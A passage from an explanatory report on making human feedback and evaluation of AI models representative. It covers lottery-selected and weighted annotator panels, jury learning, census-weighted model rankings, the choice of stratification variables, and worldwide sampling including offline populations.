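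The researchers used the lottery in two ways. In the hard scheme, they drew one panel and trained only on its 5,737 comparisons, with each member counting equally. In the soft scheme, they trained on everyone's comparisons and weighted each one by its annotator's inclusion probability.

Inclusion probabilities make sensible weights because people from scarce groups are more likely to be selected. In the earlier example, a panel of 100 with 50 seats for each group would give members of A a 6.25% chance of selection and members of B a 25% chance. These probabilities equal the post-stratification weights, 0.625 and 2.5, divided by 10.

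Sana and colleagues proved that the two schemes have the same loss on average. Write L for the average loss on one annotator's comparisons and π for that annotator's inclusion probability. Then:

hard loss for one panel = (sum of L over the panel's members) / 145

average hard loss over the lottery = (sum of π × L over the whole pool) / 145

The second line follows from the first because each annotator is on the panel in a fraction π of all draws. Every panel has 145 members, so the values of π add up to 145. The second line is therefore the average of everyone's loss weighted by π, which is the definition of the soft loss.

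The researchers started from three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so that earlier feedback would not affect the results. For each size, they compared the base model without further training to four trained versions: one trained on all comparisons without weights, one trained on PRISM's census-matched US sample, and one trained with each of the two DemPO schemes.

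The scoring used the 75 principles from Anthropic's panel of Americans. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, and all five versions answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in a different order each time. The table gives the average number of other versions that each version beat in a ranking, from 0 to 4.

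| Trained on | Annotators | Comparisons | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| Census-matched US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Nothing (base model) | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

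The order was the same at every model size, and at 8 billion parameters five of the other ways of combining the rankings also produced it. In head-to-head comparisons at that size, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted model with a probability of 0.618 and the soft panel's model beat it with a probability of 0.520, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The soft scheme's advantage is statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.506 to 0.534), but it amounts to winning 52 comparisons in 100 instead of 50.

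Sana and colleagues also report that the benefit grows with model size. The soft scheme's lead over the unweighted model doubled, from 0.038 at 1 billion parameters to 0.076 at 8 billion, and the hard panel's lead over the census-matched sample also grew. But across the three model sizes, the hard panel's lead over the unweighted model rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53. The largest model also came from a different release of Llama than the other two, so size was not the only difference.

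### How much of the gain comes from representativeness?

The hard panel matched the United States on seven attributes, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, with 27 in the UK and 62 elsewhere. A married Protestant graduate in another country could fill a seat meant for an American with those characteristics. Sana and colleagues accepted this to have enough people to choose from, which is a reasonable compromise for testing a method. But the panel scored higher than PRISM's census-matched US sample, which is hard to explain if the score measures how well a model reflects American values.

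The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN may do better because it protects people with rare combinations of characteristics and treats people with the same characteristics alike. But those are properties of the lottery, and the researchers drew only one panel from it. Another draw would have produced different people and conversations, and possibly a different score. The confidence intervals don't account for this because the researchers calculated them by resampling the judge's rankings, not by drawing new panels.

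The proof shows that the soft scheme represents the same population as the hard one. The soft scheme also uses ten times as much data, yet at 8 billion parameters it gained only about a seventh as much over the unweighted model. If the panel was a typical draw, something other than demographic balance must account for most of the hard panel's lead.

The trained models could still differ, even though the proof shows that the two losses are equal on average for any given model. Training on one panel produces a model that suits that panel's preferences, and the average of many such models need not behave like one model trained on the average loss.

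Repeated training on the same comparisons is another possible explanation. All the models had 3,538 training updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset, so the hard panel's model was trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times. Because the two smaller datasets had changed the models more, the researchers retrained those models with fewer updates until the amount of change matched. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, which is good evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, although the hard panel's model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times.

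Two more models would have helped to separate these causes. One, trained on 145 annotators chosen at random without quotas, would show whether a small group does well whatever its make-up. The other would use the whole pool and give each person equal weight. The researchers' unweighted model gives each comparison equal weight, so the soft scheme's small gain combines the effect of equalising people's contributions with the effect of demographic weights.

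Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and ranked the answers, and no person, from Anthropic's panel or elsewhere, judged them. The model's five rankings of each set of answers agreed well with one another, but this doesn't show that they were accurate. It also had a mild preference for longer answers, which won 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably conclude that this preference can't explain the main ranking. However, it is larger than the soft scheme's advantage over the unweighted model, so a modest difference in length could affect that comparison.

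Sana and colleagues compare two ways of correcting data that PRISM's creators had already collected. One draws a hard panel from the data and discards most of it, and the other weights all of it. The experiment therefore doesn't test their conclusion that making feedback representative when collecting it works better than correcting it afterwards. There is fairly strong evidence that the corrections changed the models, but only weak evidence that they did so by making the models more representative.

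### Jury learning

Weighted training fixes the balance of annotators in the model, so a developer who later wants a different balance has to train again. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models each annotator separately, so the person using the system can choose the balance after training.

The researchers built the jury learning system to detect toxic comments, using 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each from a pool of 17,280 annotators. Annotators rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed about 36% of the time. Jury learning trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that none of them has rated, whereas standard practice is to train a classifier to predict the majority view on each comment. The model works much like a film recommendation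 service, combining the text of the comment with the annotator's groups and past ratings.

The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, with three members from each of four ethnic groups. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

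Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The researchers' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone.

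A developer could set the jury to match the census, which would resemble MRP but with predictions for individual people rather than groups. The moderators instead gave more seats to people who are often targets of abuse, which is a judgement about whose opinion matters most on this subject. The method makes such judgements visible and easy to change, but it can't show whether they are right. The evaluation also didn't test whether the communities preferred the new decisions.

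The pool also limits simulated jurors. Gordon and colleagues note that the median protects against poor predictions for a few jurors, but less well against errors that affect most of them. If the women who signed up to rate comments were less easily offended than other women, a jury of 12 women would be too lenient, however many times the system redrew it. The interface does block juries drawn from a group with too few annotators, and prompts the user to collect more data.

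### Weighting an evaluation to the census

Developers can also weight the tests that compare finished models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models based on judgements from 23,404 people in the United States and the UK. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. They set out to avoid the self-selection of sites such as LMArena, where nobody knows who the voters are.

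Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three turns, the participant said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, such as communication style, or declared a tie. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the two countries.

Their statistical model gives each AI model an overall skill and then adjusts it for each group, pulling uncertain adjustments towards zero, much as MRP does. A final step averages the adjustments by each group's share of the population:

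population skill = overall skill + 0.577 × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 for people under 35, zero for people aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 for people aged 55 and over, and that these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. The average age adjustment is then −0.03. This is multiplied by 0.577 (1/√3), which keeps the three sets of adjustments from dominating the result, so age lowers the model's score by about 0.02. The US and UK censuses don't ask which party people support, so the population shares for political groups have to come from another source.

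Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came second. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Developers have since released newer models, so the differences between groups are of more lasting interest than the ranking. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

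How much the ranking could show also depended on which quality people judged. Participants declared a tie in 10% of the overall judgements, but in 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that these qualities rarely come up when people choose their own topics, and that researchers should test them with specially designed conversations. No weighting scheme would help, because the conversations reveal little about safety whoever takes part.

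The formula also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. The researchers tested this on how often people declared ties, by checking whether pairs of characteristics had effects beyond their separate ones. These combined effects explained 7% of the variation between groups for age and politics in the United States, but about 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK. Part of the UK figure may be noise, because some groups had very little data, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26 observations. The researchers kept the simpler model because they had too little data to estimate every combination of three characteristics reliably.

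Petrova and colleagues report only the weighted ranking, so the effect of the census step is unknown. It may have been small, since they had already recruited similar numbers from each group and a badly skewed pool needs more correction. They have published the data, so other researchers could rank the models without the weights and compare the two rankings.

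## Which characteristics should a panel be balanced on?

Quotas, lotteries and weights can balance a panel only on characteristics that the organiser has chosen. Anthropic's organisers chose age, gender, income and geography. Sana and colleagues chose seven characteristics, which included religion and marital status but not income. Survey researchers call such a characteristic a stratification variable, and a good one meets four tests:

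- It predicts the judgements the panel will make.
- It predicts who takes part.
- The organiser knows how common each category is in the target population.
- The law allows its use, and the people concerned accept it.

Balancing a panel on a characteristic can reduce bias only if the characteristic predicts both how people judge and whether they take part. Men made up 89% of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered its survey, but if men and women ranked replies alike, a gender quota would not have changed the rankings.

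### How well do demographics predict judgements?

The best evidence comes from datasets in which several people rated the same texts and researchers recorded the raters' characteristics. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten of them. They estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between the texts, and how much the raters' characteristics could predict. The table shows five of the ten, with a US election for comparison.

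| What people judged | Explained by the text | Explained by raters' characteristics | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 24% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Social acceptability of behaviour | 34% | 9.7% | 57% |
| Irony | 20% | 9.1% | 71% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 29% | 2.9% | 68% |
| Politeness of emails | 44% | 1.4% | 55% |
| Whom to vote for as US president, 2012 | – | 71.9% | 28% |

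Across the ten datasets, raters' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their ratings, even though three of the datasets recorded attitudes as well as demographics. Hu and Collier suggest that votes are easier to predict because American politics has become so polarised. Views on how a chatbot should discuss politicians may well be easier to predict than these ratings but harder to predict than votes.

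A later analysis of tweets labeled for sexism supports the same conclusion. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in labels to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Neither gender nor age made a significant difference. But annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If the comparison group called a tweet sexist half the time, African annotators would do so about 6% of the time.

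In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help a computer model predict individual ratings. They trained a model on toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, grouped by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, then shuffled people among the groups at random and trained it again. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the random ones. But the model could also learn from each person's other ratings, which an organiser choosing a panel doesn't have.

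*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographics help a model predict the ratings of people it had not seen in training. It used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans on five subjects, including politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding a new person's age, gender, race and education barely improved on predictions from the text alone. Demographics had seemed to help with people the model had already seen, but mostly with those whose combination of characteristics was unique and so identified them individually.

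Emotional reactions to news are an exception. In *iNews* (2025), the news items alone explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted, and adding a detailed personal profile raised this to 28.6%. A model given each respondent's identity reached 31.7%, so the profile captured about five-sixths of the consistent differences between people. This suggests that results elsewhere are weak partly because of which characteristics researchers chose to record.

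### Effects that depend on the text

An effect can be small overall but strong on particular texts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and measured seven of their attitudes. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found posts expressing prejudice against Black people less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative raters (−0.37). Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs explained 26% of the variation in ratings and politics 14%. On the same posts, the gaps between women and men and between Black and White raters were each about 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to about 2.5% and 1% of the variation respectively.

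These percentages are for each person's average over several posts, which smooths out random variation, so they aren't comparable with Hu and Collier's. Conservative raters were less likely to see prejudiced posts as toxic but more likely to see posts in African American English that way. A model that gives politics a single effect across all posts would average out these opposite tendencies. This may partly explain why Hu and Collier found that demographics and attitudes together explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings from the same study.

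In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such effects in four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself once the researchers allowed for some individuals being harsher than others. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had found that race and age affected ratings in one of these two datasets. That dataset contains 13,036 ratings from only 262 people, so a few harsh individuals can look like a difference between groups, which Maurer and colleagues think may explain the discrepancy. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so they could have missed real but modest differences.

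Most of the clear effects in those two datasets came from the texts themselves, such as how many negative or hateful words they contained. Only a few were interactions between people and texts, such as hateful words raising older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another of the four datasets, raters' views about the particular comment, such as whether a website should remove it, were better predictors than demographics. But an organiser can't balance a panel on these views before showing people the comment.

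### From individual judgements to a panel's average

An organiser needs a panel whose average is right, and doesn't need to predict each member's answer. Group averages can be far apart even when most of the variation is within groups. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

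That is a gap of 34 percentage points, yet race explains only about 12% of the variation among these 48 people, because many in each group disagreed with their group's majority. The gap is also uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 27 points even if the raters were random samples, and Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration.

The arithmetic is simple when a characteristic divides the public into two equal halves and opinion is evenly split overall. If p and q are the shares of each half who hold a view, then:

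share of variation explained = (p − q)²

The last column of the table gives the error if one half of the public supplies 70% of the panel.

| Gap between the two halves | Variation explained | Error in the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% | 2 points |
| 20 points | 4% | 4 points |
| 34 points | 12% | 7 points |
| 85 points | 72% | 17 points |

By this estimate, the 0.5% to 10.6% that Hu and Collier found corresponds to errors of about 1 to 7 points. These errors are worth correcting when a question is closely divided, but balancing does not reduce the much larger variation within groups.

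Quotas also reduce chance differences between one panel and the next, though only slightly if the characteristic is a weak predictor. A quota on a characteristic that explains 4% of the variation reduces the margin of error for a random panel of 100 from 9.8 points to 9.6.

### Ten characteristics compared

| Characteristic | Predicts judgements? | Predicts taking part? | Population figures | Lawful and acceptable? |
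|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes for preferences between chatbots, weakly for offensiveness | Yes, the median age of OpenAssistant volunteers who were surveyed was 26 | Census | Rarely disputed |
| Gender | Weakly, except perhaps on subjects such as slurs against women | Yes, especially in technical communities | Census | Rarely disputed |
| Education | Weakly | Yes, graduates were more likely to volunteer for the Swiss assembly | Census | Rarely disputed, but hard to check |
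| Income | Rarely tested | Probably, since people in less permanent housing drop out of assemblies more often | Official surveys | Many people prefer not to say |
| Region | Sometimes strongly between countries, rarely tested within them | Yes, people who lived near the organisers were more likely to volunteer in Switzerland | Census or population register | Rarely disputed, and easy to check |
| Ethnicity | Yes on some content about race, otherwise mixed | Yes, Hispanic people made up 6% of one online sample but 19% of US adults | Census in some countries | Sensitive |
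| Religion | Little reliable evidence | Yes, Protestants made up 31% of the same sample but 46% of US adults | Census in some countries, polls in others | Sensitive |
| Political leaning | Yes on political questions and some content about race | Yes, about 15% of people on the right volunteered in Switzerland, against 25% of others | Polls and election results | Sensitive |
| Use of AI | Rarely tested | Very probably, especially online | Surveys, which date quickly | Rarely disputed |
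| Attitude to AI | Probably, since optimists are more likely to approve of how models behave | Yes, some online recruits were more optimistic than the public | Polls | Rarely disputed, but easy to misreport |

Petrova and colleagues found that age changed the ranking of AI models more than ethnicity or politics did, which makes it a stronger candidate for balancing a panel on chatbots. Older people also found it harder to choose between models, declaring a tie in 12.5% of overall comparisons, against 9.7% for people under 35. Petrova and colleagues did not test gender, education or income, so their data can't show how age compares with those.

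Organisers need to check apparent effects before relying on them. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to react differently to posts full of slang and misspellings. But Hindu raters had happened to rate more of these posts and had mostly judged them not hateful, so the pattern reflected who had rated which posts.

Data protection law limits the use of sensitive characteristics. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations use data on ethnic origin, religious belief and political opinion only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. Some volunteers will decline to answer, and the organiser can't count them towards a quota for that characteristic. Countries also differ in what they measure. The French census doesn't ask about ethnicity, and the US census doesn't ask about religion.

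OpenAI couldn't legally hire annotators by demographic characteristics for InstructGPT. A company in that position may be able to weight the ratings afterwards, if enough contractors agree to report those characteristics.

### Too many combinations

Seven characteristics with four categories each produce 16,384 combinations, which no panel could fill. An organiser can fill only a few properly, as DICES shows. It crossed three age groups with four ethnic groups to make 12 combinations, and aimed for ten people in each. At the same panel size, adding gender would have left five people per combination, and adding three levels of education as well would have left fewer than two. Aroyo and colleagues kept the number of categories low partly to make recruitment easier and partly to keep each group large enough to analyse.

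Most organisers match each characteristic separately, which can go wrong when the effect of one characteristic depends on another. In one dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

Suppose the public and a panel are both half young and half old, and both half liberal and half conservative. The proportions who find a comment hateful are hypothetical.

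| Group | Find the comment hateful | Share of the public | Share of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young liberals | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| Young conservatives | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| Older liberals | 70% | 15% | 25% |
| Older conservatives | 30% | 35% | 25% |

The panel meets every quota, but 50% of its members find the comment hateful, compared with 46% of the public. An organiser who suspects such an effect can set quotas for the four combinations of age and politics, instead of separate quotas for each characteristic.

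It is hard to choose which combinations should have a joint quota because their effects are unstable. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 raters into two halves that had similar characteristics and had rated the same texts. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. An organiser who picks combinations from one pilot study could therefore be balancing the panel on chance patterns. It seems safer to use a joint quota only where several studies agree or there is a strong reason to expect an effect.

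### Quotas on opinions

Some climate assemblies balance their members on opinion as well as demographics. House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. It chose its members partly by how concerned they were about climate change, using targets from an opinion poll.

The argument for balancing a panel on concern about its subject is that this concern often affects who volunteers. In the real pool discussed earlier, about 4% of volunteers were less concerned about climate change, compared with 20% of the public. If 20% of less concerned people and 70% of everyone else supported a new fuel tax, support would be 60% among the public but 68% on a panel with the same share of less concerned people as the pool.

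Demographic quotas would correct this only as far as demographics predict concern. Sap and colleagues found that some of the seven attitudes they studied were closely related to demographics and others were not. Even after balancing on gender, age and party, the sample for *Chain of Alignment* was more optimistic about AI than the public.

The simplest objection to balancing on opinions is that people can misreport theirs to improve their chance of selection, and methods such as Goldilocks only partly limit how much this helps them. An organiser could hide the relevant question among others so that volunteers can't tell which answer matters, but this makes it harder for them to check that the lottery was fair.

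There is also no census of opinions. If the organiser takes the target from a poll of people who signed up to an online survey panel, the poll may overstate enthusiasm for AI just as the pool does, and the quota will reproduce the bias it was meant to remove. A good probability sample reduces this problem, but the target still depends on how the question is worded. Asking whether people are "concerned" about AI will produce a different target from asking whether they are more concerned than excited.

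The strongest objection is that a quota on opinions can fix the outcome. If a poll shows that 58% of the public want chatbots to refuse medical questions, and the organiser gives such people 58 of 100 seats, the panel will start with a split the poll already showed. That would make the panel pointless if its members were only surveyed. In an assembly, the starting balance does not determine the final one, because members can change their minds. The Belgian panel came to trust AI much more over three weekends.

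A quota on general concern about AI, rather than on views about the proposals themselves, would avoid most of this circularity and still correct for enthusiasts' greater willingness to take part. For a panel on AI, such a quota is probably worth the risk of some false answers if a recent probability survey can supply the target.

### Extra places for small or heavily affected groups

An organiser can measure a small group's opinions more precisely by recruiting more of its members than a proportional panel would include, then weighting their answers down to the group's share of the public. The table shows the effect for a group that makes up 10% of the public, on a panel of 200 drawn at random within each group.

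| Members from the group | Margin for the group, in points either way | Effective size of the whole panel | Margin for the whole panel, in points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (proportional) | 21.9 | 200 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 13.9 | 179 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 122 | 8.9 |

Recruiting 50 members looks like the best choice, because it cuts the group's margin of error by more than a third and barely reduces the precision of the overall result. Recruiting 100 would reduce that precision much more.

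Over-recruitment is harder to justify in an assembly, where each member has one vote and the organiser can't weight the result. The Belgian organisers deliberately gave people aged 16 to 24 more than a third of the seats, so that group's share of the vote was larger than its share of the public. An assembly can reduce this problem by publishing each group's votes separately, as long as the groups are large enough to keep individual votes private.

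Checks on data quality can also disturb a planned balance. The DICES researchers removed 19 of 123 raters for poor work, including six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. In the wider DICES data that Homan and colleagues analysed, one warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. The researchers then checked the flagged raters by hand. This mattered because people from a small group with distinctive views could be flagged for the same reason.

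Developers can also assign extra annotators from a group to particular material instead of enlarging that group across the whole panel. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women from different backgrounds rate texts that contain slurs against women, because annotators are less likely to disagree along lines of gender and background about other texts. This costs less than recruiting more women to rate everything.

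The developer still has to decide how much the extra annotators' answers should count. If the population had six White people for every Black person and no other groups, weighting the answers about the lynching conversation to match would give 41% who call the chatbot's reply unsafe. Counting the two groups equally would give 53%, so the choice of weights determines whether a majority calls the reply unsafe.

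Coyne argues that when a majority and a minority have very different preferences, weighting by group may be appropriate if annotators are providing evidence or exercising authority, but probably not if they are only standing in for the designers. The proportional average is the better estimate of what the public thinks, but the 70% of Black raters who called the reply unsafe are more informative than either average about whether it would hurt people.

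## How can a panel cover many countries, languages and people who are offline?

A national organiser can usually check a panel against a census, but Hadfield and Konya (2026) point out in *The Global Representativeness Index* that there is no complete list of the world's people to sample from. A worldwide organiser therefore has to build the sample country by country, from records of very different quality. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, went four decades without a census after 1984. Even the best worldwide figures can be old. Hadfield and Konya had to compare surveys with religious data from 2010 and urban and rural data from 2018.

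Opinion data are even patchier. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and found that most covered Western and Northern countries and only 10.4% compared several countries. An organiser who wants to balance a panel by members' level of concern about AI will often find no national poll on which to base the target.

Sample size also limits what a panel can show about individual countries. In a worldwide sample of 1,000, each person stands for about 8 million people. About 180 members would live in India, enough for a margin of error of 7 percentage points there, but Norway would have less than one member on average. Such a sample can estimate a world average but reveals very little about most countries. Comparing countries requires several hundred people in each, so a project that does this can usually cover only a few.

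### Who is offline

The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet (ITU, 2026). About 2 billion do not, and some groups are more likely to be offline than others.

| Group | Share offline | Comparison group | Share offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 68% | High-income countries | 7% |
| Rural residents | 37% | Urban residents | 18% |
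| Women | 26% | Men | 21% |
| Everyone except those aged 15 to 24 | 26% | People aged 15 to 24 | 14% |

Many people who count as online still have limited access. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data package costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the UN's affordability target, so a long video discussion may be expensive for participants.

Even a perfect survey of the world's internet users leaves worldwide opinion uncertain. Suppose it finds that 60% support a rule, and that 76% of people are online. If no offline person supports the rule, worldwide support is 0.76 × 60%, or 46%. If every offline person supports it, the figure is 70%. The gap between these limits always equals the share of people offline, which here is 24 points. In low-income countries, where only 32% of people are online, the same survey result would fit any level of support from 19% to 87%. True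 support is probably well inside these limits, but narrowing them requires evidence about offline people.

### Four ways to reach people

Commercial online panels are the cheapest option and can deliver answers within days, but they cover the population poorly where few people are online. The market-research company GWI describes its main study as representing internet users aged 16 and over. Until 2024 it interviewed nobody over 64, and it still leaves out older people in some countries because too few of them are online to fill a sample.

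Telephone surveys can reach people who are offline or appear on no list, because software dials random numbers. For UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the polling company GeoPoll interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including Bangladesh, Comoros and Nigeria. In some countries it combined random dialling with quotas for age, gender and education. It used online panels only in Germany and the United States, where fewer people now answer telephone surveys. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, while 32% of people of all ages use the internet. Telephone surveys therefore reach more people than online ones, but still leave out more than two in five. Telephone interviews also have to be short. An interviewer can ask whether a chatbot should give medical advice, but few people could compare four long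 answers read aloud.

Interviewers who visit homes can reach people with no phone, and can read questions to people who cannot read. In a typical design, the organiser draws districts at random, then households within each district, then one adult in each household. The interviewer returns several times if that person is out. This method is slow and expensive because every interview involves travel. The World Values Survey, which has tracked beliefs since 1981, relies mostly on such interviews. Pew Research Center (2026) mixed methods in its spring 2026 survey of global attitudes, with telephone and online interviews in some countries. Interviewers met people in person for Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* (2026). Mixing methods saves money but makes countries harder to compare, because people may give an interviewer a more socially acceptable answer than they would type into a form.

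The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis, had no register of the world's population to draw from, so it began by choosing places. A computer picked 100 points on the Earth's surface at random, favouring densely populated areas. A local organisation near each point recruited several willing people. A second lottery then chose 100 members who together roughly matched the world's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and attitude to climate change. The local organisations also helped members get online and follow the discussion, so people without a computer or English could take part.

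This "location lottery" gives every populated area a chance of selection without a list of residents. But the points fall unevenly by chance, and a country with 1% of the world's people would get no point in about 37% of draws. The local organisation also decides whom to approach, and may turn to people it already knows. The second lottery can balance recorded characteristics, but it can draw only from the people approached.

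| Method | Cost and speed | People it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial online panel | Cheap, days or weeks | Internet users who sign up for surveys | Thin in poorer and rural areas |
| Telephone sampling | Moderate, weeks | People with a phone who answer | Short interviews, and many refusals |
| Face-to-face probability survey | Expensive, often months | Almost everyone in accessible areas | Cost limits the number of countries |
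| Location lottery | Expensive for each member | People near local partners, online or not | Small groups, and partners choose whom to ask |

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the ISWE Foundation, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

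### Global Dialogues

The largest regular attempt to consult people worldwide about AI uses an online panel. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which people answer questions, write their own opinions and vote on one another's. Prolific recruits the participants, and the software company Remesh runs the discussions. The project launched in February 2025 and brings together about 1,000 people every two months.

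*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study published by Prolific, describes how Prolific recruits participants. It divides the world into regions and gives each one places in proportion to its population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, gets 8.5% of the sample. In regions where Prolific has many members, it also sets targets for sex and country. In regions where it has few, people from any country can take the places on a first-come, first-served basis. Banks says a round takes one or two weeks, compared with three to six months for traditional research on this scale.

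Hadfield and Konya measured how well the result matches the world. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Konya for Remesh, so they were assessing their own organisations' project. If a group makes up a share p of the sample and a share q of the population, then:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between p and q, ignoring minus signs)

An index of 0.8 means that a fifth of the sample would have to belong to different groups for a perfect match. The table gives the average index over seven rounds and, where the researchers calculated it, the best score that a sample of 1,000 could be expected to reach.

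| Characteristics compared | Average index | Best possible with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | – |
| Continent | 0.83 | – |
| Country | 0.60 | – |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The sample matches the world well by gender and fairly well by continent, but about 40% of participants would have to live in a different country for it to match by country. First-come recruitment probably explains part of this, because a region's quota can fill up with people from whichever countries have the most Prolific members.

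Weighting could correct the mix, but it would make the results less precise. Weighted by country, gender and age, the average round of 1,075 people has an effective sample size of 189, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points instead of 3. With weights for country and urban or rural home, the effective sample size is only 96, because the few rural participants would need very large weights. These figures cover only the groups that the survey reached.

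The World Values Survey has the opposite profile. It averages about 57,600 people in 40 countries per wave and scores only 0.20 on country, gender and age because it covers fewer countries. But its effective sample size of about 5,700 makes it a much better guide to the countries it does cover. Regional surveys do well on both measures within their regions. Afrobarometer, for example, interviewed 53,444 people in 39 countries and scored 0.53 against Africa's population, with an effective sample size of about 16,000.

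Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises the findings from 2025:

- 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month.
- 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.
- 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, and 28% expected it to make them easier to find.

CIP's participants can't be representative of the globe in their use of AI, though CIP calls them a representative sample. Even if they had perfectly matched the world's internet users, and if people who are offline cannot use a chatbot, at most 51% of the world's people could be using AI for emotional support each month. The true figure is likely to be lower, since people who join an online platform to answer questions about AI probably use it more than other internet users do. The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in their makers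 is more likely to hold among internet users generally, because the same people answered both questions.

CIP's publications are also inconsistent about what its best-known figure, 58%, measures. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives would. *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for the statement about better decisions. Banks gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots and 30% as the share who trust representatives. Anyone quoting the figure should check the published data first. The reported number of participants also varies, from "more than 6,000" to "over 10,000", while the seven rounds that Hadfield and Konya list add up to 7,522.

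For 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project planned to add countries in the Global South and to question some of the same people repeatedly, which would show whether shifts in the results come from people changing their minds or from changes in the sample. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a round on AI agents, in partnership with the industry forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

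### The Community Alignment dataset

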